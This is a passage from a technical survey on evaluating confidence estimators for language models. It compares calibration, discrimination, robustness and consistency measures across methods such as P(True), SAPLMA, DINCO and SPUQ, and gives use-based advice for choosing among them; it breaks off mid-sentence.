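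Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking for its confidence. This is free and needs no training. But rating all four options favours any method that lowers confidence, because three quarters of the rated answers are wrong. If the change lowers a model's stated confidence from 0.9 to 0.7 on every answer, and one answer in four is correct, the ECE falls from 0.65 to 0.45 and the Brier score from 0.61 to 0.39. If 80 per cent of the answers are correct, the same change leaves the ECE at 0.10 and the Brier score at 0.17. A developer should therefore test the method on answers that the system would actually give.

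### The signed gap between right and wrong answers

Most of the weaknesses of A-SST disappear if the tester has correctness labels and compares right answers with wrong ones directly. For each question q with at least one of each, let R⁺ be the set of right answers and R⁻ the set of wrong ones. The signed gap is the difference between their mean confidences, averaged over the set S of such questions:

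$$\text{Gap}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{q\in S}\left(\frac{1}{|R_q^+|}\sum_{a\in R_q^+}c(a)-\frac{1}{|R_q^-|}\sum_{b\in R_q^-}c(b)\right)$$

The gap ranges from −1 to 1. An oracle scores 1, even if a question has several different wrong answers. An estimator that depends only on the question scores 0. A random estimator also scores 0 on average, because its positive and negative differences cancel. With the same sample counts as before, the gap on the lens question is −1.00 for verbalised confidence, −0.32 for P(True), −0.23 for SAPLMA and +0.17 for sequence likelihood.

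The gap still depends on scale, and Platt scaling would reduce the +0.17 gap to +0.05. Exaggerated confidence also increases the gap. The noisy checker, which classifies 79 per cent of answers correctly and gives a confidence of 0.79 or 0.21, has a gap of 0.34. If it gave 1 or 0 instead, the gap would rise to 0.58 without any new information, while the Brier score would worsen from 0.17 to 0.21. The gap should therefore be reported with the Brier score, which reveals exaggeration, and within-question discrimination, which measures ranking regardless of scale.

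The average can also hide reversals. An average gap of 0.05 could mean a small advantage for the right answer on every question, or a large advantage on some questions and a large disadvantage on others. It helps to report the shares of questions with a positive, zero and negative gap, as Kim and Kang did for their pairs. Questions whose sampled answers are all correct or all incorrect are left out, but a tester can supply the missing kind of answer and report those questions separately.

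Labelling errors pull the gap towards zero. If right and wrong answers are equally common and the judge mislabels 7 per cent of them at random, the measured gap is 14 per cent too small. The labelled sample doesn't have to be large. If the gap varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.3, 100 questions give a standard error of 0.03. That is enough to distinguish a sequence likelihood that is on average 0.17 higher for right answers from one that is 0.17 higher for wrong answers, although A-SST would be identical for the two.

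## Checking that confidences behave like probabilities

Suppose a model gives three different birth years for the same person, and an estimator assigns each year a confidence of 0.9, whatever the prompt or the wording of the answer. P-RB and A-STB are then both 1. But only one year can be right, so at most a third of these answers are correct, and their average confidence is too high by at least 0.57. A tester can tell this without knowing the right year. A-SST would be 0 here, but it would look good for confidences of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55, even though they add up to 2.25 and the probabilities of the three years can't add up to more than 1.

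*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, a workshop paper from July 2026, derives tests called C1 from the rules that any consistent set of beliefs must satisfy. The reasoning goes back to Frank Ramsey's 1926 Dutch book argument, in which a confidence is a fair price for a bet. Someone who is 90 per cent confident in each of the three years should be willing to pay 0.90 for a ticket that returns 1 if that year is right. Together the three tickets cost 2.70 and return at most 1, so the buyer loses at least 1.70 whichever year is correct.

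### What C1 tests

C1 includes calibration and discrimination, along with five properties that need no correctness labels for the model's own answers.

Normalisation means that the confidences in all rival answers to a question sum to 1, because exactly one of them is right. The paper samples 16 answers at a temperature of 0.5 for each of 1,500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. It groups the answers by meaning, averages the confidence within each group so that no answer counts twice, and adds up the averages. The normalisation deviation is the distance between this sum and 1. For the three birth years, the deviation is 1.7.

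Two more tests use MuSiQue, a set of questions that require two steps. To answer "In which country was the director of *Jaws* born?", a model has to identify Steven Spielberg and then his country of birth. If it gets the director right with probability 0.8, and the country right with probability 0.9 once it has the director, the product rule gives 0.72 for the whole question. Conjunction consistency measures the gap between the confidence in the whole question and this product. Entailment monotonicity checks that the confidence in the whole question is no higher than the confidence in the second step alone, which is easier because the prompt supplies the director.

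The remaining properties, like robustness and stability, concern wording. For equivalent questions, the paper measures the difference in confidence between two wordings of the same fact from ParaRel, a dataset of paraphrased statements. For equivalent answers, it measures the gap between the highest and lowest confidence within a group of answers with the same meaning.

The main experiment used a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters and three estimators: verbalised confidence, P(True) and the sampling-based SliCK.

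| Measure (lower is better) | Verbalised confidence | P(True) | SliCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation deviation | 5.055 | 4.132 | 0 |
| Conjunction deviation | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.257 |
| Entailment violations | 4.9% | – | 31.0% |
| Difference between equivalent questions | 0.025 | – | 0.163 |
| Spread between equivalent answers | above 0 | above 0 | 0 |

The paper does not clearly attribute the 4.9 per cent and the 0.025 to one estimator, but they appear to belong to verbalised confidence.

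Verbalised confidence does well on three of the five measures because it is almost always close to 1. A constant confidence of 1 satisfies the product rule, since 1 = 1 × 1, and it never violates entailment or changes with the wording. It fails normalisation whenever the model gives two different answers to the same question, because their confidences add up to more than 1.

### Limits of the C1 measures

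The normalisation measure adds up confidences only for the answers that the model produced, and the right one may not be among them. If all 16 answers were wrong, an oracle would give each a confidence of 0, and its deviation under C1 would be 1. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters had a calibration error of 0.000 and a normalisation deviation of 1.000, which implies that it similarly got no answer right and stated a confidence of 0 every time. A fairer measure would count only the amount by which the sum exceeds 1.

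The deviation also grows with the number of competing answers. Three answers at 0.9 confidence each give a deviation of 1.7, and eight give 6.2. A model that gives more varied answers can therefore look less consistent than another that is just as overconfident about each answer. The test doesn't apply to questions with several correct answers.

A model can answer a whole MuSiQue question correctly without getting both steps right, although the MuSiQue measures assume it cannot. For example, it may guess that a Hollywood director was born in the United States without knowing who the director is. If it is then told the director's name, and the name is unfamiliar and sounds foreign, its confidence could reasonably fall from 0.9 to 0.6, but this would count as an entailment violation.

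Violations can also arise by chance. Suppose a model gives its main answer with probability 0.7 both to the whole question and to the second step. With 16 samples of each, the main answer's share will be higher for the whole question about 42 per cent of the time. SliCK's violation rate of 31 per cent therefore can't be read as the share of questions on which the model is inconsistent.

The same noise affects the comparison of equivalent questions. If the true probability is 0.7 under both wordings, two sets of 16 samples will differ by 0.13 on average, not far below SliCK's 0.163. A tester should run one wording twice to see how much difference sampling alone produces. But noise probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In the paper's tests of six other models, the spread across wordings rose from 0.438 to 0.508 when the number of samples increased from 4 to 16. If the spread were only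 noise, it would have shrunk.

This measure can also miss a changed answer, because it compares the highest confidence under each wording, regardless of which answer received it. If a model gives "Paris" a confidence of 0.8 under one wording and "Lyon" 0.8 under another, the difference is 0.

The paper tested nine more models, with 200 questions per task. In the Llama family, SliCK's spread across equivalent questions grew from 0.25 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.63 for the 70-billion-parameter model. This may be because a small model's samples rarely agree under any wording, so its confidence is already low and cannot fall much. Part of the paper's text reports that small models are more sensitive to wording, but its table does not support this.

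Asking a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to think step by step reduced the conjunction deviation from 0.244 to 0.144. This contradicts the abstract's claim that common interventions leave such violations unchanged. The spread across equivalent questions fell only slightly, from 0.498 to 0.488.

The paper also reports that further training on human preferences reduced a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's AUROC from 0.591 to 0.498. It names Llama 3.1 as the starting point, but the "before" figures match those for Llama 3.3 in its table, so the two models compared may differ in more than that training.

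### Dividing by the confidence in rival answers

Normalisation can also correct an estimator. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, address the suggestibility of uncertain models, which leads them to accept claims they are shown. They assume that this suggestibility multiplies the confidence in every rival answer to a question by roughly the same factor. If the undistorted confidences sum to 1, the inflated ones sum to that factor, so dividing each by the sum removes it. If a model gives each of three birth years a confidence of 0.9, the corrected confidence for each is 0.9/2.7, or 0.33.

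In a test of suggestibility, Qwen3-8B used P(True) to rate ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. The total confidence had a higher mean and median on questions the model had answered wrongly, as suggestibility predicts. But the total was close to 0 on many of those questions, so the model did not accept every claim about things it didn't know.

The DINCO method first has the model generate rival answers, called distractors. It uses beam search, which follows several probable continuations at once and finds different answers more efficiently than repeated sampling. If the model's provider does not expose token probabilities, DINCO prompts the model for a list instead. The model then rates its confidence in each answer in a separate prompt. If it saw all the answers together, it could make the confidences add up, which would remove the inconsistency that DINCO needs to measure.

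Some distractors repeat one another or agree with the main answer, so an entailment classifier gives each one two weights. With y₀ as the main answer and D as the set of distractors, the corrected confidence is

$$c_{\text{norm}}(y_0)=\frac{c(y_0)}{\max\big(1,\;c(y_0)+\sum_{y\in D}u(y)\,k(y)\,c(y)\big)}$$

The weight u shrinks when other distractors mean the same thing, and k is near 0 when a distractor does not contradict the main answer. Suppose "Everest" has a confidence of 0.9, and the distractors are "Mount Everest" at 0.9, K2 under two different names at 0.6 each, and "Kangchenjunga" at 0.3. "Mount Everest" counts for almost nothing because it does not contradict "Everest", and the two names for K2 count half each, so the sum is 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.8. Dividing 0.9 by 1.8 lowers the confidence in "Everest" to 0.5. The maximum in the denominator keeps the correction from raising a confidence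 when the sum is below 1.

Finally, DINCO averages the corrected confidence with the share of sampled answers that agree with the main answer. Each method in the table except plain P(True) could use about ten model calls; DINCO used them for five distractors and five samples.

| Method | ECE, Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA | AUROC | ECE, GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.240 | 0.817 | 0.547 | 0.644 |
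| Agreement among samples | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.220 | 0.750 |
| Normalised P(True) | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.164 | 0.729 |
| DINCO | 0.097 | 0.879 | 0.089 | 0.786 |

With Qwen3-8B, agreement among 100 samples was still worse calibrated than DINCO. DINCO used about a third more compute than agreement among ten samples.

Normalisation improves AUROC here because the divisor differs between questions, which changes how answers to different questions rank against each other. Candidate answers to the same question have roughly the same divisor and keep their order. Normalisation therefore helps a system decide which questions to leave unanswered, but not which of several answers to choose.

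The correction depends heavily on recognising equivalent answers. Without the classifier's weights, normalised P(True) had an ECE of 0.358 and an AUROC of 0.778 on TriviaQA, worse than uncorrected P(True). DINCO also did worse without token probabilities. When GPT-4.1 had to state its confidence as a number, DINCO had a lower AUROC than agreement among samples (0.605 against 0.750), although its ECE was better (0.161 against 0.220).

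Putting the constraint into the prompt takes less compute. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares 24 methods that need only a model's text output. In one of them, verbalised probability distribution, the model is prompted for several candidate answers plus "None of the above", with confidences that sum to 1. Across three open-ended datasets and four models, this method had an average ECE of 0.14 and an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.23 and 0.72 for a prompt requesting reasoning, one answer and its confidence.

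This suggests that a joint prompt can help even though it hides inconsistency. The comparison does not show whether the gain comes from the required sum or from making the model consider alternatives. A normalisation test is uninformative for this method because the prompt fixes the sum.

### Testing sampling-based estimators

Sampling-based estimators satisfy normalisation for a similar reason. If six of ten sampled answers say "Everest", three say "K2" and one says "Kangchenjunga", the confidences are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. They sum to 1 because they are shares of the same ten samples, and equivalent answers get equal confidence because they belong to the same group. SliCK's two zeros in the C1 results therefore follow from how it calculates confidence, and the July 2026 paper describes them as a reference point for the other estimators, not as a success.

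Xia and colleagues leave these estimators out of their comparison because of the same circularity. If a tester computed their measures on the ten samples above, the counts alone would determine the results, with A-STB equal to 1 for any question and A-SST equal to 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

A split of five against five gives both answers a confidence of 0.5 and an A-SST of 0. This is not necessarily a mistake. We can check by collecting many such questions and measuring what share of the answers are correct. If half are correct, the confidence is right. If only 30 per cent are, then four in ten of these questions had no correct answer in the sample, and the estimator is overconfident.

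A fair test of stability and sensitivity needs two separate pools of samples. The tester uses the first pool to estimate the confidences. If it contains twelve answers of "Concave" and eight of "Convex" to the question about lenses, their confidences are 0.6 and 0.4. The second pool supplies the answers to be scored. A judge matches each one to a group of answers from the first pool, and an answer that matches none, such as "Bifocal", gets a confidence of 0.

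The estimator can now fail. If the judge matches "Concave" but not "Concave lens" to the "Concave" group, they get confidences of 0.6 and 0, and A-STB falls. If it wrongly matches "Convex" to that group, "Convex" and "Concave" both get 0.6, and A-SST falls. Scoring a new answer also removes a small bias, because an answer in the estimation pool always counts as agreeing with itself.

To test robustness, the tester keeps one answer fixed and draws a new estimation pool under each reworded prompt. Small pools lower the robustness score, P-RB, even if the wording has no effect. With ten prompts, ten samples for each and a true probability of 0.6, sampling noise alone gives a P-RB of about 0.86, compared with about 0.95 for 100 samples per prompt. The tester should therefore also draw the same number of pools under one unchanged prompt and compare the two P-RB values.

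### Rewording as a source of confidence

Resampling does little to expose an error that the model repeats every time. *SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore rewords the prompt as well. In its example, GPT-3 was asked "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" and wrongly answered "No" with a probability of 92 per cent. Four rewordings produced "Yes", "No", "Yes" and "No", each with a probability of at least 83 per cent. Two of the four agree with the original answer, so the confidence in that answer is 0.50.

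The full method gives more weight to rewordings that stay closer to the original prompt, and for longer answers it measures text similarity instead of exact agreement. It can also raise the temperature, add meaningless tokens or change the system message, the general instruction that precedes a conversation. Gao and colleagues chose among these options using 30 labelled examples. Paraphrasing the question worked best in more than half of the cases, and the benefit levelled off at about five variants. In tests on five models from OpenAI and Google, the method's ECE was on average half that of the baselines.

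Later results for SPUQ are more modest. In Wang and Zhang's comparison, SPUQ had an average AUROC of 0.776 on open-ended questions, while the best method that samples from an unchanged prompt reached 0.783. With GPT-5-mini, however, SPUQ had the highest AUROC of all 11 sampling-based methods on two of three datasets. This could be because a stronger model repeats its errors more consistently, but one model and 500 questions per dataset are weak evidence.

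Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, vary only the wording of a multiple-choice question. They have a model answer ten reworded versions by greedy decoding, which involves no sampling, and use the share of the most common answer as its confidence. They tried four kinds of rewording, from replacing words with synonyms to expanding the question with extra detail.

For a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters on difficult science questions, expansion lowered the ECE from 0.258 to 0.133 and raised the AUROC from 0.5 to 0.847. The baseline was weak, since it gave every answer a confidence of 1. Accuracy also fell from 74 to 60 per cent, and Yang and colleagues suspect that some rewordings destroyed the meaning of the question. The Brier score therefore barely improved, and it got worse on an easier set of questions.

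They also explain mathematically when this share equals the model's own probability. With two options, let m be the margin by which the model's final layer favours option A, averaged over rewordings, and let e be the random change in that margin from one wording to another. The model picks A whenever m + e is positive. If e follows a logistic distribution with scale s, then

$$P(\text{A})=P(m+e>0)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right)$$

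For s = 1, this is exactly the probability that the model assigns to A at the average margin. Yang and colleagues assume that s = 1 and find that the distribution of e is often close to the one they assume. But the confidence also depends on the strength of the rewording. For the same model and question, a margin of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88 when s = 1 and 0.73 when s = 2.

An estimator that combines several rewordings of a question into one confidence should be tested on rewordings it has not used. If it computes a confidence from ten rewordings, testing robustness on the same ten compares that number with itself, and P-RB is 1. The tester should write at least 20 rewordings, compute one confidence from ten and another from the rest, and compare the two for the same answer. Ideally, the second set rewords the question in a different way, for instance by expanding it if the first set only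 swapped synonyms.

The starting prompt needs to vary too. If a user had typed the first rewording of the Jay-Z question, GPT-3 would have answered "Yes". Only one of the other four versions agrees, so with equal weights "Yes" would get 0.25. Two people who ask the same question in different words would see "No" at 0.50 and "Yes" at 0.25. These confidences sum to 0.75, although one of the two answers must be right. The sum is below 1 because the method does not count the answer being scored as agreeing with itself. Counting it would give confidences of 0.6 for "No" and 0.4 for "Yes".

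SteerConf, another method in Wang and Zhang's comparison, varies how cautious or confident the prompt asks the model to be. It multiplies the mean stated confidence by two factors. The first falls as the stated confidences vary more, so a lack of robustness lowers the score, and the second rises with how often the answers agree. If five prompts produce confidences of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and four of the five answers agree, the score is 0.70 × 0.83 × 0.80 = 0.47. SteerConf and a simplified version of DINCO stood out among the methods that combine several signals. As with the other rewording methods, testing SteerConf's robustness requires steering prompts that were not used to compute the score.

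### Consistent but wrong

In the lens example, verbalised confidence was 1.00 for the wrong answer and 0.00 for the right one. These numbers sum to 1, so they pass the normalisation test, and DINCO's division would leave them unchanged.

Many different sets of confidences can satisfy the same rules. For example, lowering the sampling temperature raises the shares of common answers and lowers those of rare ones, but the shares still sum to 1. Checking normalisation therefore cannot show which temperature, if any, makes the shares match how often the answers are correct. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* has to assume that, at the test temperature, the frequency of an answer equals the model's degree of belief in it. Even if this holds, the belief may be wrong. SliCK satisfied normalisation exactly but was still far from perfectly calibrated.

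Widespread misconceptions are the hardest case. A model that has learned one may repeat it in every sample and under every rewording, and assign almost no confidence to the alternatives. SPUQ, DINCO and sample counting would then all give the wrong answer a confidence close to 1, and only a comparison with the correct answer would reveal the error.

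## Comparing estimators and choosing one

No estimator does well on every measure, so choosing one means deciding which failures are acceptable in the application. Xia and colleagues made the broadest comparison available, testing ten open models with 7 to 123 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. Repeating their experiments would take about 600 hours of processing on high-end graphics chips, so most testers will want to shortlist a few estimators first.

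The table shows averages on PopQA for the eight open models that are tuned to follow instructions. The other two are reasoning models.

| Estimator | ECE | Brier | AUROC | P-RB | A-STB | A-SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Boosted probability | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Platt scaling | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
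| P(True) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Attention score | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Hidden score | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| SAPLMA | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| P(IK) | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Calib1 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

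The models are right roughly 30 per cent of the time, so a constant confidence of 30 per cent would have a Brier score of about 0.21. Only SAPLMA, P(IK) and Calib1 do better. The attention and hidden scores match it because they are nearly constant themselves, which also explains their low ECE. The other five methods do worse, although four of them rank answers well. The stability column is of little use here because its values are higher than in the paper's main results and seven methods tie at 1.00.

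Platt scaling could probably do better than these results show. Like the attention score, it passes a single number through a fitted S-shaped curve, yet its ECE is 0.26 and the attention score's is 0.05. The fitting may have ended too early. In four of the individual cases that Xia and colleagues publish, the scaled scores fit σ(ap + b) with a close to 1 and b between about −0.5 and 0.2, as if the fitting had stopped near a starting point of a = 1 and b = 0. With a = 1, the curve shrinks every difference between two scores to a quarter or less, which matches the fall in sensitivity from 0.21 to 0.04 and in variation between prompts from 0.05 to 0.01. A complete fit might need a much steeper curve, which would lower the ECE but also bring back some of the variation.

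### How the measures relate

Xia and colleagues rank the combinations of estimator and model on each measure and compare the rankings with Kendall's τ. This is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that are in opposite orders. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is therefore (1 + τ)/2.

| Measures | τ | 95% interval | Pairs in the same order |
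|---|---|---|---|
| ECE and Brier score | 0.64 | 0.59 to 0.70 | 82% |
| Robustness and stability | 0.50 | 0.44 to 0.57 | 75% |
| ECE and AUROC | 0.30 | 0.23 to 0.37 | 65% |
| Sensitivity and AUROC | 0.26 | 0.20 to 0.33 | 63% |
| Robustness and sensitivity | −0.47 | −0.53 to −0.40 | 27% |
| Stability and sensitivity | −0.80 | −0.82 to −0.76 | 10% |

Estimators that rank answers better (higher AUROC) also tend to be worse calibrated (higher ECE), so choosing one involves a trade-off. In the PopQA table, the attention and hidden scores are at one extreme of this trade-off and boosted probability is at the other.

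The three measures proposed by Xia and colleagues add information to the usual scores, since none of their correlations with ECE, Brier score or AUROC exceeds 0.33 in absolute value. Xia and colleagues also conclude that the three measures capture complementary dimensions, whereas ECE and the Brier score are strongly related. But stability and sensitivity, two of the three, are more closely related to each other than ECE is to the Brier score. A tester who knows how two estimators compare on stability can correctly predict how they compare on sensitivity nine times out of ten.

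Much of this relationship could come from how widely an estimator spreads its scores. Suppose an estimator has a P-RB and an A-STB of 0.90 and an A-SST of 0.20, and a developer moves every score halfway towards the overall mean. This halves all differences between scores, so P-RB and A-STB rise to 0.95 and A-SST falls to 0.10, while the AUROC stays the same. If ten estimators differed only in how far their scores were moved towards the mean, robustness and stability would have a τ of 1, and stability and sensitivity a τ of −1. The observed values have the same signs. By a rough calculation, leaving out P(IK), which is always perfectly stable and completely insensitive, would only weaken the correlation of −0.80 to about −0.75, so P(IK) isn't the main cause.

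Spread is only part of the explanation. On GPT-4o, P(True) is both the most stable of the five estimators (0.988) and the most sensitive (0.226). The τ between stability and sensitivity is +0.2, although five estimators on one model are a small sample. A good estimator can therefore avoid the trade-off if its scores vary with meaning rather than wording. To check whether an estimator does this, a tester has to divide the measures by the spread or compute them from percentiles.

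### Why an average rank misleads

Xia and colleagues also combine the measures into one ranking using the mean reciprocal rank. On each measure, the best method gets 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. A method's final score is its average across the measures. P(IK) ranks first overall, although it cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

Reciprocal ranks reward first places heavily and hardly penalise last places. With ten methods and six measures, a method that ranks first on one measure and last on the other five scores (1 + 5 × 0.1)/6 = 0.25, the same as a method that ranks fourth on all six. P(IK) always ranks first on stability because it ignores the answer. Ranking first there instead of fifth adds 0.133 to its average, while ranking last on sensitivity instead of fifth lowers it by only 0.017.

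The average also counts related measures separately, so an estimator with a narrow spread gains on both robustness and stability but loses only on sensitivity. Ranking also treats small differences like large ones. If we apply the method to the rounded values in the PopQA table and let tied estimators share the better rank, the attention and hidden scores tie for first at 0.58, even though they have the lowest AUROCs in the table. P(IK) comes sixth at 0.38.

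### Model size and reasoning training

Estimators do not reliably improve with model size. Xia and colleagues find that verbalised confidence generally becomes more robust and stable as models grow, but its sensitivity shows no consistent trend. For the other estimators, the effect of size depends on the model family and the measure. The evidence is limited because no family in the study has more than three sizes. The Mistral family also combines two small reasoning models with a large model from an earlier generation, so its models differ in more than size. Xia and colleagues fit curved trend lines to the results, but a parabola can pass exactly through any three points, so the bends in these lines are little evidence of a real pattern.

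The results for reasoning models are similar to those for the other models. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the short factual questions, which need little reasoning. Still, on all four datasets, verbalised confidence has a higher ECE in the reasoning models (for example, 0.71 instead of 0.59 on PopQA), and sequence likelihood has a higher AUROC but a lower sensitivity. These differences may not come from reasoning training, because the reasoning group consists of only two Ministral models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

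### Newer models and other tasks

All the models in that comparison date from 2024 and 2025. *Beyond Calibration: Temporal LLM Confidence Assessment Across Languages and Local Settings* (Kale, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 750 trivia questions, 500 mathematics problems and 400 logic puzzles. Each model stated its confidence twice, once after seeing only the question and once after writing an answer. The first number is a verbal counterpart of P(IK).

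| Model and task | AUROC before answering | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.567 ± 0.053 | 0.606 ± 0.051 | 0.195 | 0.194 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.719 ± 0.047 | 0.751 ± 0.048 | 0.381 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.679 ± 0.055 | 0.690 ± 0.049 | 0.483 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.656 ± 0.055 | 0.703 ± 0.046 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.500 ± 0.092 | 0.791 ± 0.085 | 0.188 | 0.108 |
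| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.767 ± 0.057 | 0.695 ± 0.049 | 0.341 | 0.472 |

Kale concludes that confidence before answering is too unreliable to decide which questions to send to another model. That is clearly true for Claude on mathematics, where it was no better than chance. In the other five rows, the 95 per cent intervals for the AUROCs before and after answering overlap, and Claude's calibration on logic puzzles was worse after answering. A developer therefore has to test a question-level estimator on the intended model and task. Verbalised confidence is still not good at ranking trivia answers in newer models. GPT-5.4's AUROC of 0.606 is about the same as the 0.60 that Xia and colleagues found for older models on TriviaQA, although the prompts and correctness rules differ. Kale did not reword prompts or compare several answers to one question, so robustness and sensitivity remain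 untested on these models.

On mathematics, a low ECE can again accompany a weak estimator. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three calibrated signals on five small Qwen models, using factual questions and mathematics problems. On the 842 questions with all three signals, verbalised confidence had the lowest ECE (0.037) and agreement among ten samples had the highest (0.070). But agreement had the best Brier score (0.147 against 0.171) because its resolution was twice as high. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task behind these figures, calibrated verbalised confidence never exceeded 0.50.

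Other benchmarks show the same split between calibration and discrimination. In *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026), which covers multiple-choice questions about medical images, the negative log-likelihood of the option label was among the best methods for ranking answers on 11 of 12 models but among the worst calibrated on several. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) also finds that, in high-stakes domains, the best-calibrated methods are not necessarily the best at identifying correct answers.

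### Choosing by use

Starting from the decision that the confidence estimates will support is better than averaging ranks. The tester lists the measures on which a failure would undermine that decision and sets a minimum standard for each before looking at any results. The tester then compares calibration and discrimination only among the estimators that meet every minimum.

| Use | Condition to pass first | Then compare |
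|---|---|---|
| Abstaining, with a fixed prompt | none of the three new measures | AUROC, Brier score |
| Abstaining, with changing prompts | robustness | AUROC and Brier score over all prompts |
| Routing a question before answering | works without an answer; robustness if prompts vary | AUROC, cost |
| Showing confidence to a person | robustness and stability | Brier score, ECE |
| Choosing among candidate answers | ranks right above wrong answers within questions | accuracy of the chosen answer |

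When the prompt is fixed, Xia and colleagues' data support relying on the usual scores for abstention. On PopQA, a tester would then choose SAPLMA, which has the best Brier score and AUROC. Its weak robustness would not matter as long as the prompt never changes.

**Abstention under changing prompts.** If users word their instructions differently and the developer allows a harmless rewording to change the confidence by a standard deviation of at most 0.05, the minimum P-RB is 0.95. In the PopQA table, P(True) and SAPLMA fail with 0.92. Sequence likelihood just passes, but only for instructions that ask for a short answer, since Kim and Kang found much larger shifts without that request. Verbalised confidence passes with 0.98, but its AUROC of 0.65 makes it a poor choice, and its P-RB on PopQA falls to about 0.90 if the confidence prompt changes instead.

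Among the remaining estimators, boosted probability has the highest AUROC (0.86), followed by sequence likelihood and Platt scaling (0.83), P(IK) (0.82) and Calib1 (0.77). But boosted probability has an ECE of 0.58, so its scores must average almost 0.9 on questions that the models mostly get wrong. Its P-RB of 0.98 was measured on these uncalibrated scores. If calibration made the differences between scores five times larger, the variation between prompts would grow from 0.02 to 0.10 and P-RB would fall to 0.90, below the minimum. The tester should therefore calibrate every estimator before checking its robustness.

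P(IK) is already close to calibrated, so we can compare its variation between prompts with its useful spread. The uncertainty term of the Brier score is about 0.21 here and P(IK)'s Brier score is 0.16, so its resolution is at least about 0.05, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.22. Rewording the prompt moves its confidence by 0.03, about a seventh of that standard deviation. The same calculation gives about a ninth for Calib1 and about a third for SAPLMA. The attention score's resolution is too close to zero for a meaningful ratio.

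From this table, P(IK) is the reasonable provisional choice, but it needs two more checks. The first is on answers that change when the prompt is reworded, which P-RB leaves out. On PopQA, about 40 per cent of rewordings changed the answer. A system has to decide whether to abstain on these answers too, so the tester should compute the AUROC and Brier score over the answers from all prompts, each with its own correctness label. The second check is on new kinds of questions. On the other three datasets, P(IK)'s AUROC is only 0.64 to 0.68, while boosted probability reaches 0.71 or 0.72 and could be the better choice if it stays robust after calibration.

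P(IK) should also beat a simple classifier that counts the words in the question. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes on hidden states, taken before the model generated any answer, to predict whether its sampled answers would disagree. At the earliest layer where the probe became useful, a word-based classifier did at least as well in 9 of 11 factual settings. These probes predicted disagreement rather than correctness, but P(IK) could also rely on the question's wording.

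In the original version of their paper, Xia and colleagues recommended Platt scaling and Calib1 when robustness and stability are critical. Both have high P-RB scores, but Platt scaling abstains on the same questions as sequence likelihood if their thresholds match. Calib1 has a lower AUROC than sequence likelihood on all four datasets, by 0.06 to 0.10. It is still a sensible choice if the system exposes only text and the developer has labelled answers.

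**Choosing among candidate answers.** If a system samples ten answers and must return one, P(IK) is useless because it gives all ten the same score. A minimum A-SST of 0.10 would keep P(True) (0.26), sequence likelihood (0.21) and SAPLMA (0.11). It would exclude Platt scaling (0.04), even though Platt scaling would pick the same answer as sequence likelihood every time. A minimum on the raw A-SST is therefore a poor filter here. It is better to apply the minimum to percentiles, or to skip it and measure within-question discrimination directly.

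SAPLMA has a higher pooled AUROC (0.88) than sequence likelihood (0.83) or P(True) (0.80). But pooled AUROC can be a bad guide to choosing an estimator, as *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper tests a linear probe trained on the hidden states of two reasoning models, at the point between the reasoning and the answer. The probe's ECE on TriviaQA was only 0.015 for Qwen3-14B, and its AUROC on another factual dataset was 0.913. However, its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers to the same question was only 0.650 for the Qwen model and 0.637 for the Ministral model. Picking the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as picking the most frequent answer. SAPLMA uses hidden states from the end of the answer and may do better, but its pooled AUROC is not evidence that it does.

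There is more direct evidence for P(True), which had the highest within-question discrimination in the tests by Taubenfeld and colleagues. Xia and colleagues recommend P(True) and sequence likelihood for sensitivity "at the cost of robustness". The PopQA table supports this for P(True), which has the highest sensitivity and ties for the lowest P-RB. But on GPT-4o, its P-RB is 0.976, higher than that of sequence likelihood or verbalised confidence, so P(True) is not always less robust. The case for sequence likelihood is weaker because its sensitivity is almost the same whether or not the two answers differ in correctness.

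Taubenfeld and colleagues' weighted vote is an alternative to picking the single most confident answer. It gives the m samples these weights:

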